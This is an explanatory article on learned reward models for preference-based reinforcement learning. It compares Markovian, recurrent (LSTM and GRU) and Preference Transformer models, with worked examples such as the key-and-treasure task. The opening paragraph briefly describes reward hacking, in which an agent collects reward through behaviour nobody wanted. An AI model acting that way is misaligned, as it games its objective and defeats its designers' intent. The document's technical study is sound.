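# Recurrent and Transformer Reward Models for Learning from Human Preferences over Behaviour

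## Comparing behaviour segments and why history can matter

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to act. At each step the agent reads the state of its surroundings (for a simulated robot, the positions and speeds of its joints), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, and training adjusts the policy to achieve a high total reward, the return. Somebody has to supply the reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard simulated walker whose reward, written by hand, goes up for staying upright and moving forward and down for effort. Many goals are hard to express this way, and a careless formula can lead to reward hacking, where the agent collects reward through behaviour nobody wanted.

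An alternative is to learn the reward from human preferences. A person watches pairs of short clips of behaviour and picks the better one in each pair, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to assign rewards that agree with those choices. The simplest reward model scores each step separately. Recurrent networks and transformers can let the reward at a step depend on what happened earlier. They process the past differently, so the choice between them could affect how well a reward model works on long clips, how many comparisons people have to make, and how much an engineer can learn by inspecting the model.

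### From choices to step rewards

A segment $\sigma = ((s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_H,a_H))$ is a stretch of behaviour of $H$ steps, each a state and an action. In each query, a person compares two segments, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used clips of one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the query. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the transformer reward model of that name, used segments of 100 steps, about three seconds of video, and also allowed ties. The label $y$ is 1 if the person prefers $\sigma^1$, 0 if the person prefers $\sigma^0$, and 0.5 for a tie.

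To learn from such labels, a model needs a rule that turns numbers into choices. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In its general form, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, every item has a hidden positive strength $p$, and a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Here the items are segments. If $S(\sigma)$ is the segment score, the single number that a reward model gives to a whole segment, then the strength is $e^{S(\sigma)}$ and the rule becomes

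$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{e^{S(\sigma^1)}}{e^{S(\sigma^1)}+e^{S(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\sigma^1)-S(\sigma^0))}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who wins.

The standard reward model scores a segment by summing the rewards of its steps, $S(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$. It is Markovian, meaning the reward at a step depends only on that step's state and action. The formula is still in common use. *PrefMoE* (2026), for instance, uses it as the starting point for a newer kind of reward model.

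Training then makes the observed answers as probable as possible, by minimising the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all queries:

$$L = -y\log P - (1-y)\log(1-P),$$

where $P$ is short for the predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$.

Suppose an untrained model gives the three steps of $\sigma^1$ the rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the three steps of $\sigma^0$ the rewards 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The segment scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a person prefers $\sigma^1$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person prefers $\sigma^1$, 1.31 if they prefer $\sigma^0$, and 0.81 for a tie. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $P-y$, so training adjusts the scores almost three times as strongly after the surprising answer (slope 0.73) as after the expected one (slope −0.27).

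Because the score is a plain sum, that push applies equally to the reward of every step in a segment, including steps that had no bearing on the person's choice. The model can't tell from a single query which steps mattered, so it has to learn this over many queries from the states and actions that recur in preferred segments. The rewards are also not uniquely determined, because adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged when the segments are equally long. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned rewards before use. They also assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one segment is clearly better.

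### The key and the treasure

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) describes a small task whose reward a Markovian model cannot learn. An agent in a square with sides of length 1 can move up, down, left or right by about 0.1 per step, or stay put. The square has a key zone near the bottom (heights 0.1 to 0.3) and a treasure zone near the top (heights 0.7 to 0.9), both in the middle horizontally. Each step inside the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the key zone earlier in the episode, and 0 otherwise. The state contains only the agent's position, so no single state records whether the agent has the key.

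In this example, the agent walks straight up and down the middle in two segments, and we ignore the small random noise that the task adds to each move. In segment A, it starts in the key zone at height 0.2, climbs to 0.8 and comes back down to 0.3. In segment B, it starts without the key at height 0.7, just inside the treasure zone, then goes up to 0.8, down to 0.2 and back up to 0.6, where the segment ends. Each segment lasts 12 steps, and the two contain exactly the same 12 pairs of position and action in a different order. Segment A earns 3 because the agent spends three steps in the treasure zone with the key, while segment B earns nothing because the agent visits the treasure zone only before it gets the key.

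A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so any Markovian reward model gives A and B the same score and a preference probability of exactly 0.5, regardless of its parameters or how many labels it was trained on. If people always prefer A, the loss on this query stays at about 0.69. A model with the true rewards would predict A with probability 0.95, for a loss of 0.05.

A Markovian model could still rank the clips correctly in some of this task's queries. If it learned to reward being in the key zone, it would rank a clip with both key and treasure above one with treasure alone. But it would also reward an agent for staying in the key zone, where the true reward is zero.

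Early and colleagues trained several models to predict the return of whole episodes. On the key task, the Markovian model had a mean squared error of 7.76, against 0.36 to 0.49 for three models built on recurrent networks. These results confirm that the Markovian form fails on this task. They don't show how a model trained on preferences would perform, because the labels were exact returns computed by a program, which carry much more information than a person's choice between two clips.

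If the designer knows what is missing from the state, the fix is easy. In the key task, adding one bit for "has the key" makes the reward Markovian again. Early and colleagues generalise this by making the reward also depend on a hidden quantity $h$, so that $G=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})$ with $h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$, where $G$ is the return and $\delta$ is the rule that updates $h$ at each step. In the key task, $h$ is the added bit. In most real tasks, nobody can list in advance which facts about the past a person will care about, so the model has to learn both $h$ and its update rule from the labels. Christiano and colleagues had already faced a mild version of this problem. Their reward model for Atari games took the last four observations as input instead of one, and in a footnote they suggested a recurrent network for cases where the reward depends on the whole history.

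### Two assumptions that come apart

Kim and colleagues object to the standard model on two grounds. It assumes that the reward at a step depends on the current state and action only, and it assumes that a person judges a segment by adding up its step rewards with equal weight. It is easy to run these together, since the Preference Transformer drops both at once. Its segment score has the form

$$S(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

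where $\hat r_t$ may depend on all the steps up to $t$, and the importance weight $w_t$ may depend on the entire segment. History dependence concerns what a step's reward may see. Weighting concerns how the step rewards combine into a score.

Rewards can depend on history without the steps being weighted unequally, and the reverse is also possible. The recurrent models that Early and colleagues recommend have history-dependent rewards and add them up with equal weight. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides the opposite case. It includes a set of scripted teachers, programs that answer queries from a known reward function in place of a person. Its "myopic" teacher multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $0.9^{H-t}$, so the last step counts in full, a step ten places earlier counts for about a third, and one fifty places earlier counts for almost nothing. The rewards themselves stay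 Markovian. The order of steps therefore affects this teacher's answers, but whether the agent holds the key does not, and the teacher would rate a clip that ends in the treasure zone highest in either case.

| | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sees the current step only | Reward model of Christiano and colleagues (robot tasks) | Myopic scripted teacher of Lee and colleagues |
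| Reward also sees earlier steps | Recurrent models of Early and colleagues | Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues |

If the reward at each step can depend on the whole past, weighting the steps does not enlarge the set of segment scores a model can express. For any scoring rule, we can define the reward at step $t$ as the score of the first $t$ steps minus the score of the first $t-1$. These rewards depend only on the present and past, and their plain sum ranks segments exactly as the original rule does. So a recurrent model with equal weights could in principle imitate a person who reacts only to the best moment and the last one. Conversely, a weight that depends on the whole segment could be close to zero at a treasure step without the key, even if the reward depended only on position. Weighting does change how the score is divided among the steps. It may also change how easily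 a network finds a good fit from a few hundred labels, but that is an empirical question.

### Why people's judgements might need either one

The main argument for history dependence is that people watch a clip in order, so an early event can affect how they see a later one. Kim and colleagues and Early and colleagues both make this argument, and both add that a state rarely contains everything relevant to the task. Early and colleagues point out that the hidden quantity could be in the environment, like the key, or in the viewer's head, like a mood soured by earlier events; the mathematics is the same in both cases.

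The argument for weighting comes from psychology. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips of varying length. The viewers rated their feelings continuously during each clip and rated the whole clip afterwards. Their feelings at the most intense moment and at the end together best predicted the overall rating, and the clip's length mattered little. This pattern became known as the peak-end rule. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found the effect large and robust. Kim and colleagues cite Kahneman's later work on the rule and an eye-tracking study in which video-game players took longer and moved their eyes more at states that could bring a large reward or penalty.

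However, *From Experience to Memory* (Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues, 2019) found that when 40 students watched a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with a real plot, the average of the ratings predicted the remembered experience better than peak and end did. For segments of equal length, an average is the equal-weight sum up to a constant factor, so the result for this film favours the assumption that Kim and colleagues reject. All these studies asked people how they felt, which is different from asking which of two three-second clips shows a robot doing its job better.

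Evidence closer to the task does not distinguish between the two assumptions. In the user study of *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared robot clips with the summed task reward displayed above each one. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower sum, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy. They may have weighted the clumsy moment heavily or seen it in the light of what came before, but they may just as well have been adding up a different Markovian reward that penalises clumsiness. The arguments from viewing order and from peaks and endings are reasons to build history-dependent or weighted models, but neither is a test of a recurrent network or a transformer.

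### The two kinds of network, and learning from a fixed dataset

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step, it computes a fixed-size vector, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the new input. The usual kinds, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), use learned gates to control how much of the old state each update keeps.

A transformer keeps a separate vector for each step and lets each step use information directly from the others through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes from the contents of the steps. Causal attention lets a step use only itself and earlier steps, while bidirectional attention lets it use the whole segment.

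In the key task, a recurrent reward model has to keep the visit to the key zone in its hidden state until the agent reaches the treasure, while a transformer can attend to that earlier visit when the agent gets there. Early and colleagues thought transformers were an unnatural fit for this kind of problem because they have no hidden state that moves forward in time, but Kim and colleagues built a transformer reward model the following year.

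Most experiments that compare the two use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The dataset holds states and actions but no rewards. People compare some segments from it, the reward model trains on their answers and then assigns a reward to every step (relabelling), and an ordinary offline learning algorithm trains a policy on the relabelled data. Christiano and colleagues instead worked online, drawing new queries from the new behaviour their agent kept producing. Kim and colleagues chose the offline setting to concentrate on the quality of the reward. Their labelling took little effort, with between 100 and 1,000 queries per dataset and at most ten minutes of a person's time for most datasets. Researchers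 usually judge the reward model by how well the final policy performs, which is an indirect test because the learning algorithm and the recorded behaviour also affect that score.

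## How a recurrent reward model scores a segment

A recurrent reward model passes information from one step to the next only through its hidden state, so an early event can affect a later reward only if the hidden state still contains some information about it.

For step $t$ the calculation is

$$x_t = E(s_t,a_t),\qquad (h_t,c_t)=\mathrm{LSTM}(h_{t-1},c_{t-1},x_t),\qquad \hat r_t = F(h_t,x_t),$$

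and then $S(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r_t$. The feature extractor $E$ is an ordinary feed-forward network that turns the raw state and action into more useful features. The LSTM updates the memory, and the head $F$, another small feed-forward network, outputs the reward. These networks can be tiny. In the model that Early and colleagues recommend for tasks like the key and the treasure, the extractor outputs 32 features, the LSTM's output is just two numbers, and the head turns these 34 numbers into one reward.

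### The LSTM and the GRU

An LSTM carries two vectors of equal size from step to step. The memory cell $c_t$ stores information, and $h_t$ is the part of it that the rest of the network can use. With $\operatorname{sig}(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ for multiplying two vectors entry by entry, the update is

$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
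i_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
o_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c)\\
c_t &= f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The model learns the matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ in training and uses the same ones at every step. The forget gate $f_t$ is the fraction of the old memory that the cell keeps, the input gate $i_t$ is the fraction of the new candidate $\tilde c_t$ that it adds, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the memory passes into $h_t$. If the forget gate is near 1 and the input gate is near 0, the memory stays almost unchanged. If both are near 1, each step adds the new candidate to the old memory, so the cell can count.

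A GRU does a similar job with fewer parts:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_u x_t + U_u h_{t-1} + b_u)\\
\rho_t &= \operatorname{sig}(W_\rho x_t + U_\rho h_{t-1} + b_\rho)\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h(\rho_t\odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)\\
h_t &= (1-u_t)\odot h_{t-1} + u_t\odot\tilde h_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The GRU has no separate memory cell or output gate, so the head receives the same vector that stores the past. A single update gate $u_t$ replaces the forget and input gates, so adding new content always removes an equal share of the old state. The reset gate $\rho_t$ controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. With 32 features and a two-number state, the GRU has 210 adjustable weights, compared with 280 for the LSTM.

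Each new GRU state is an average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so a state that starts at zero stays in that range, while an LSTM's cell can keep growing. This might matter when the reward depends on a long count, although a GRU can still count in small increments over a limited range. A GRU could replace the LSTM in a preference reward model without any other change. Published examples are hard to find, so these points about GRUs come from the equations alone. Kim and colleagues used an LSTM as the recurrent model in their comparison with the Preference Transformer.

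### One memory cell for the key task

In the key task, the treasure zone pays 1 per step, but only after a visit to the key zone. One LSTM cell is enough to represent this reward, and it's possible to set its gates by hand. Suppose the feature extractor outputs $k_t$, which is 1 in the key zone and 0 elsewhere, and $z_t$, which is 1 in the treasure zone and 0 elsewhere. Choose

$$i_t=\operatorname{sig}(20k_t-10),\quad f_t=\operatorname{sig}(10-20k_t),\quad o_t=\operatorname{sig}(20z_t-10),\quad \tilde c_t=\tanh(10),$$

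and let the head output $\hat r_t = 1.31\,h_t$. Each gate is then 0.99995 or 0.00005, close enough to 1 or 0. The candidate is always about 1. In the key zone the input gate opens and the forget gate closes, so the cell becomes 1. Everywhere else the cell keeps its value, and the output gate opens only in the treasure zone. The factor 1.31 is there because $\tanh(1)$ is 0.76.

The table follows the cell through segments A and B from the earlier example. It starts at 0 in both.

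| Segment and steps | Heights | Zone | Cell | Output gate | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1–2 | 0.2, 0.3 | key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 3–5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 6–8 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | treasure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, 9–11 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 12 | 0.3 | key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, 1–3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.7 | treasure | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, 4–6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
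| B, 7–9 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, 10–12 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | neither | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are within 0.01 of 3 and 0. The model predicts a 0.95 probability that a person prefers A, whereas any Markovian model can only predict 0.5.

The forget gate has to close in the key zone. Otherwise, each extra step there would add another 1 to the cell, and an agent that stayed longer would later earn up to 1.31 per treasure step instead of 1.

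In this solution the input and forget gates always add up to 1, which is the restriction built into a GRU. A one-unit GRU with $u_t=\operatorname{sig}(20k_t-10)$ and a candidate of 1 therefore stores the key equally well. It has no output gate, so the head has to switch the reward on in the treasure zone, for example with $\hat r_t=\max(0,\,z_t+h_t-1)$. This works only if the head receives $z_t$ directly from the feature extractor, as it does in the architecture above.

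### Learning the memory from returns

A hand-made solution shows that the network can represent the reward. It doesn't show that training would find it. Early and colleagues tested this on whole episodes with known returns. Their formulation, described earlier, has a reward $R$ that depends on a hidden quantity $h$ and a rule $\delta$ that updates $h$ at each step. Given episodes with returns $G_1,\dots,G_N$, training looks for approximations $R'$, $\delta'$ and a starting value $h'_0$ that minimise the squared error

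$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(G_i-\sum_t R'(s_{i,t},a_{i,t},h'_{i,t+1})\Big)^2,\qquad h'_{i,t+1}=\delta'(h'_{i,t},s_{i,t},a_{i,t}).$$

Here $h'_{t+1}$ is the hidden state after the model has processed step $t$, written $h_t$ in the LSTM equations. The LSTM's gates serve as $\delta'$, and the head serves as $R'$. Individual steps and the hidden quantity have no labels. This is called multiple instance learning, in which each label belongs to a bag of items and the model has to learn what each item contributes.

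Early and colleagues compared three LSTM models with a Markovian network.

Early and colleagues took the embedding-space LSTM from the multiple instance learning literature. It reads the whole episode and predicts the return from the final hidden state, so it outputs no step rewards. To get them, they apply the prediction head to the hidden state at every step, treat each output as the return so far, and subtract the previous step's output.

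The instance-space LSTM applies the head at every step, treats each output as a reward and predicts the return as the sum of these rewards. Training the return prediction therefore also adjusts the step rewards.

The skip-connection LSTM adds a direct path from the feature extractor to the head. Because this path carries information about the current step, the hidden state can mainly store information about the past instead of having to store both. Kim and colleagues later used this version as their LSTM baseline.

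### How well the models recovered the rewards

Four of the five test tasks, including the key task already described, take place in the same square and last 100 steps. Their only state is the agent's position. In Timer, the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 after that. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right at constant speed. In Charger, every step in a zone at the bottom adds 0.02 to a charge, up to a maximum of 1, and the treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge. The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft simulation with eight state variables and up to 500 steps. The craft has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover.

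Early and colleagues generated 5,000 episodes of random actions for each task in the square and filtered them to get a wide spread of outcomes. In the Key dataset, half of the episodes earn some reward, a quarter never reach the key, and a quarter reach it but get no treasure afterwards. The 9,762 Lunar Lander episodes came from agents trained on the true reward, because random actions would almost never land the craft.

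The table gives the mean squared error on test episodes, first for the return and then for the reward at single steps. The figures are averages over ten repeats, except for Lunar Lander.

| Task | Markovian network | Embedding-space LSTM | Instance-space LSTM | Skip-connection LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.151 / 101.8 | 7.313 / 0.263 | 0.605 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.24 / 0.068 | 13.04 / 3.033 | 11.13 / 0.069 | 5.307 / 0.026 |
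| Key | 7.764 / 0.011 | 0.360 / 0.010 | 0.488 / 0.002 | 0.391 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.783 / 0.025 | 0.689 / 0.037 | 0.628 / 0.005 | 0.125 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.297 / 0.000075 | 0.416 / 0.001202 | 1.223 / 0.000093 | 0.501 / 0.000074 |

The square root of the return error falls from 2.8 treasure steps for the Markovian network to 0.6 for the skip-connection LSTM on the Key task, and from 11.4 to 0.8 on Timer. The skip-connection LSTM has the lowest return error on three tasks and comes close to the embedding-space model on the other two. The Moving task is hard for every model, presumably because the reward depends on exactly where the zone is at each moment.

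On Timer, the instance-space LSTM predicts returns with about one eighteenth of the Markovian network's error, but its step rewards are no more accurate and possibly slightly less so. This is probably because a return fixes only the sum of the step rewards. Let $\Phi_t$ be any quantity that depends on the history up to step $t$ and is zero at the start and at the last step. Adding $\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}$ to the reward at every step changes the individual rewards but not the return. A history-dependent model could therefore delay all of the reward for the treasure until step 100. A Markovian model has far less freedom to do this because it doesn't keep track of the reward it has delayed.

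The embedding-space model has a related problem. Subtracting the scores of successive beginnings of an episode always gives step rewards with the right total, as the previous section showed. But in training the head only received hidden states from the ends of episodes, so it was never trained to predict the return partway through an episode. As a result, its step error on Timer is 101.8, hundreds of times larger than the Markovian network's. Early and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the model was never trained on these rewards.

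The Lunar Lander figures need more caution than the others. Many LSTM runs got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, and the researchers reported only the five of the ten runs with the best step rewards. Even in these runs, the skip-connection model's step error is indistinguishable from the Markovian network's, although its return error is less than a quarter as large.

Early and colleagues also knew in advance that two numbers could capture the hidden quantity in every task, so they limited the LSTM's hidden state to two numbers, which makes it easy to plot. Nobody knows in advance how many numbers would capture what a person's judgements depend on. The returns were also exact, except in a separate test with scrambled labels. The results are good evidence that the skip-connection LSTM can learn a history-dependent reward from thousands of informative labels, but they don't show how well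 it would do with a few hundred human answers.

### Does the reward need a network with a hidden state?

Early and colleagues call transformers an "unnatural fit" because the architecture does not closely mirror their formulation. An LSTM's vector and gates correspond directly to the hidden quantity and its update rule, whereas a transformer only exchanges information between steps.

However, the formulation doesn't require such a state. It defines $h$ as a function of the visible states and actions so far, with a fixed starting value. Repeatedly substituting the update rule into itself shows that $R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1})$ depends only on steps 1 to $t$. Any network that receives those steps could compute the reward without storing $h$ between steps.

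In the key task, the hidden bit records whether any earlier step was in the key zone. Attention can find this in one operation. Suppose it gives each key-zone step a score of 10 and every other step a score of 0, and makes the weights proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If one step out of 100 was in the key zone, that step gets 99.6% of the weight. If none was, the key zone gets no weight. Timer is even easier for a transformer that receives each step's position as an input, provided that the sequence begins at the start of the episode, whereas an LSTM has to learn to count to 50. For Charger, a transformer could average over the past to find the share of steps spent charging, then multiply by the number of steps.

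Some hidden quantities are simpler to track with a recurrent network. In Push Switch, a toy problem from Early and colleagues' initial tests, each button press flips a switch, and the reward depends on whether the switch is on. A recurrent network only has to store one bit and flip it at each press. The task is harder for a transformer that averages over the past, because one more press among $t$ steps changes the average by only $1/t$ but reverses the answer. As the sequence gets longer, the later layers have to detect smaller differences.

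Other reward models also do without a carried state. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023) stacks $M$ consecutive state-action pairs into one input and gives the stack a single score. Sliding this window along a trajectory produces overlapping samples. Such a model can handle the key task if the visit to the key falls inside the window. *PrefMMT* (2024) uses a transformer to produce a sequence of history-dependent rewards and sums them to score the segment. Kim and colleagues used the Preference Transformer to train a simulated one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 human answers. A reward for that behaviour must depend on how many rotations the robot has completed, and an agent with a Markovian reward model failed to learn it. This is an example of a transformer learning a history-dependent reward from real preferences, although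 the experiment didn't include a comparison with an LSTM.

So "unnatural fit" is best read as a guess about which network learns more easily, and that could depend on the hidden quantity. Attention can draw directly on the step where an event happened, which helps if people's judgements depend on whether it happened, but a recurrent update may be easier to learn if they depend on a condition that keeps switching. A carried state also has the practical advantage of summarising the past in a small vector. Early and colleagues added this vector to the agent's observations when they trained policies, so that the agent could also tell whether it had the key.

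### From returns to comparisons

Early and colleagues never trained their models on comparisons, although they noted that rankings would need a different loss. Kim and colleagues rebuilt the skip-connection LSTM and replaced the squared error with the cross-entropy loss to train it on comparisons. They also doubled its hidden dimensions to match the Preference Transformer, but didn't give the resulting sizes. The network still processes each segment separately from the same initial hidden state, and the two reward sums then go into the Bradley-Terry formula.

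The labels now carry less information. A choice between two clips gives at most one bit, as *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024) points out, or about 1.6 bits if the person can also call a tie. A return in the Key dataset can carry up to about 4.3 bits on average. Whether the return is zero gives one bit, and in the half of the episodes where it isn't, which whole number it is gives up to 6.6 more.

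Comparisons also constrain the rewards less than return labels do. If segments A and B are labelled with returns of 3 and 0, the predicted rewards must add up to those totals. The label "A is better" fits totals of 103 and 100 just as well as 3 and 0, and it fits 30 and 0 better because a wider gap lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps widening the gap unless some people prefer B or call it a tie, or something in the network limits the rewards. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) limits the reward by passing it through a tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1.

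A recurrent model can also add an amount to each reward that depends only on the step number. When two segments have the same length, this amount cancels out, just as a constant does. A Markovian model can't add such an amount unless the state includes a clock, but an LSTM can learn to count steps. Its rewards could therefore rise steadily over every segment without affecting the predicted preferences. Training on return labels would at least force these additions to sum to zero over an episode.

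Finally, the labels in Early and colleagues' experiments covered whole episodes, while people usually compare short segments cut from longer recordings. Suppose a clip begins just after the agent has picked up the key. The viewer can see the key in the agent's hand, so they will count the treasure steps that follow. The LSTM receives only the positions in the clip and starts from its initial state, which in the hand-made solution means "no key". Another clip with the same positions might show an agent without the key and get the opposite label. Neither a larger hidden state nor a transformer limited to the same clip would help, because the step where the agent picked up the key is outside the input.

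## How the Preference Transformer scores a segment

The Preference Transformer computes a reward $\hat r_t$ and an importance weight $w_t$ for each step, and the segment score is $S(\sigma)=\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula and cross-entropy loss as the other reward models.

The network has two parts. A causal transformer turns each step into a vector that can contain information about that step and all earlier ones. The preference attention layer, which Kim and colleagues designed for this model, then computes the rewards and weights from those vectors.

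### From steps to vectors

A segment of $H$ steps enters the network as $2H$ vectors, one for each state and one for each action. A linear layer maps each state or action to 256 numbers, and layer normalisation brings these numbers to a common scale. The network then adds a position code, a learned vector that depends only on the step number, so the state and action of the same step share one code.

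The causal transformer uses self-attention. It multiplies each input vector $e_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i=W_Q e_i,\qquad k_i=W_K e_i,\qquad v_i=W_V e_i.$$

Position $i$ then receives a weighted average of the values at its own and all earlier positions:

$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\langle q_i,k_j\rangle/\sqrt m)}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp(\langle q_i,k_{j'}\rangle/\sqrt m)}.$$

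Here $\langle q_i,k_j\rangle$ is the dot product of the query and the key, and $m is their dimension. The exponentials make every weight positive, and dividing by their total makes the weights sum to one; together these steps are called softmax. Each position therefore gives the most weight to positions whose keys best match its query, regardless of how many steps separate them. The restriction $j\le i$ makes the attention causal.

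The model does this in parallel with four sets of matrices, called attention heads, and combines the results. It adds the combined result to the original vector, which preserves information about the current step alongside the information attention collects from earlier steps. A small feed-forward network then processes the sum at each position separately.

The layer has $2H$ outputs, but the next part of the model needs only one vector $x_t$ per step. If the state comes before the action in each pair, then of the pair's two outputs, only the one at the action's position can depend on both.

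Without the position code, a model with one causal layer would give the same output at a given step whatever the order of the earlier steps, because it averages over them. But the code counts from the start of the segment, which may not be the start of the episode.

One causal layer is enough for the key task. As the previous section showed, attention can find an earlier visit to the key zone in one operation, so a single head can output a number $m_t$ that is close to 1 after such a visit and 0 before it. If $z_t$ is 1 in the treasure zone and 0 elsewhere, the feed-forward network can compute or closely approximate $\max(0,z_t+m_t-1)$, which is about 1 for each treasure step in segment A and 0 for each one in segment B. The GRU solution in the previous section used the same formula, with a stored bit in place of $m_t$.

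### From vectors to a score

The preference attention layer also uses self-attention, but with a single head and no causal restriction, so every step can attend to the whole segment. The value at each step is a single number, the reward $\hat r_t$, instead of a vector. The layer computes $\hat r_t$ from $x_t by a linear map, so any more complicated dependence on the past has to come from the causal transformer.

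Let $A_{it}$ be the attention that step $i$ gives to step $t$:

$$A_{it}=\frac{\exp\langle q_i,k_t\rangle}{\sum_{t'=1}^{H}\exp\langle q_i,k_{t'}\rangle}.$$

The queries and keys here are new ones, computed from the vectors $x_t$. The output at step $i$ is $z_i=\sum_t A_{it}\hat r_t$, and the segment score is the average of these outputs. Swapping the order of the two sums shows where the importance weights come from:

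$$S(\sigma)=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H} z_i=\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}A_{it}\hat r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big(\frac1H\sum_{i=1}^{H}A_{it}\Big)\hat r_t=\sum_{t=1}^{H}w_t\hat r_t.$$

The weight $w_t$ is the average of column $t$ of the attention matrix, that is, the average attention that step $t$ receives from all steps, including itself.

The table works through a segment of three steps with rewards 1, 0 and 2.

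| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Weighted sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Attention from step 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Attention from step 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Attention from step 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Importance weight (column average) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

The average of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.5 is 1.4, which is also what the importance weights give directly: $0.2\times1+0.2\times0+0.6\times2=1.4$.

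A second segment has three rewards, all equal to 1. Both segments have a reward sum of 3, so a model that adds up rewards would predict a probability of 0.5 that a person prefers the first. The Preference Transformer gives the second segment a score of 1 whatever the weights are, because a weighted average of equal numbers is that number. It therefore predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or 0.60, that a person prefers the first segment.

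The attention matrix affects the score only through its column averages. If all three rows were (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the score would still be 1.4. For a segment of 100 steps, the matrix has 10,000 entries, but the loss depends on them only through 100 importance weights. A preference label therefore gives no direct information about which step should attend to which.

### Rewards depend on the past, weights on the whole segment

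The reward $\hat r_t$ depends only on steps 1 to $t$, because it is a function of $x_t$ and the causal transformer blocks information from later steps. The weight $w_t$ depends on every step, because later steps contribute to the softmax denominator and add their own rows to the attention matrix.

Suppose the third step of the example instead has a reward of 0 and a key that attracts less attention. Steps 1 and 2 keep their rewards of 1 and 0, as well as their queries and keys, so the first row still divides its attention between them in the ratio 1:1, and the second row in the ratio 1:3. If the new third step gets 0.2 in each row, the first two rows become (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The third row can change freely because its query is new. If it becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the importance weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and the score is 0.4. Changing step 3 has doubled the weight of step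 1 without changing step 1's reward.

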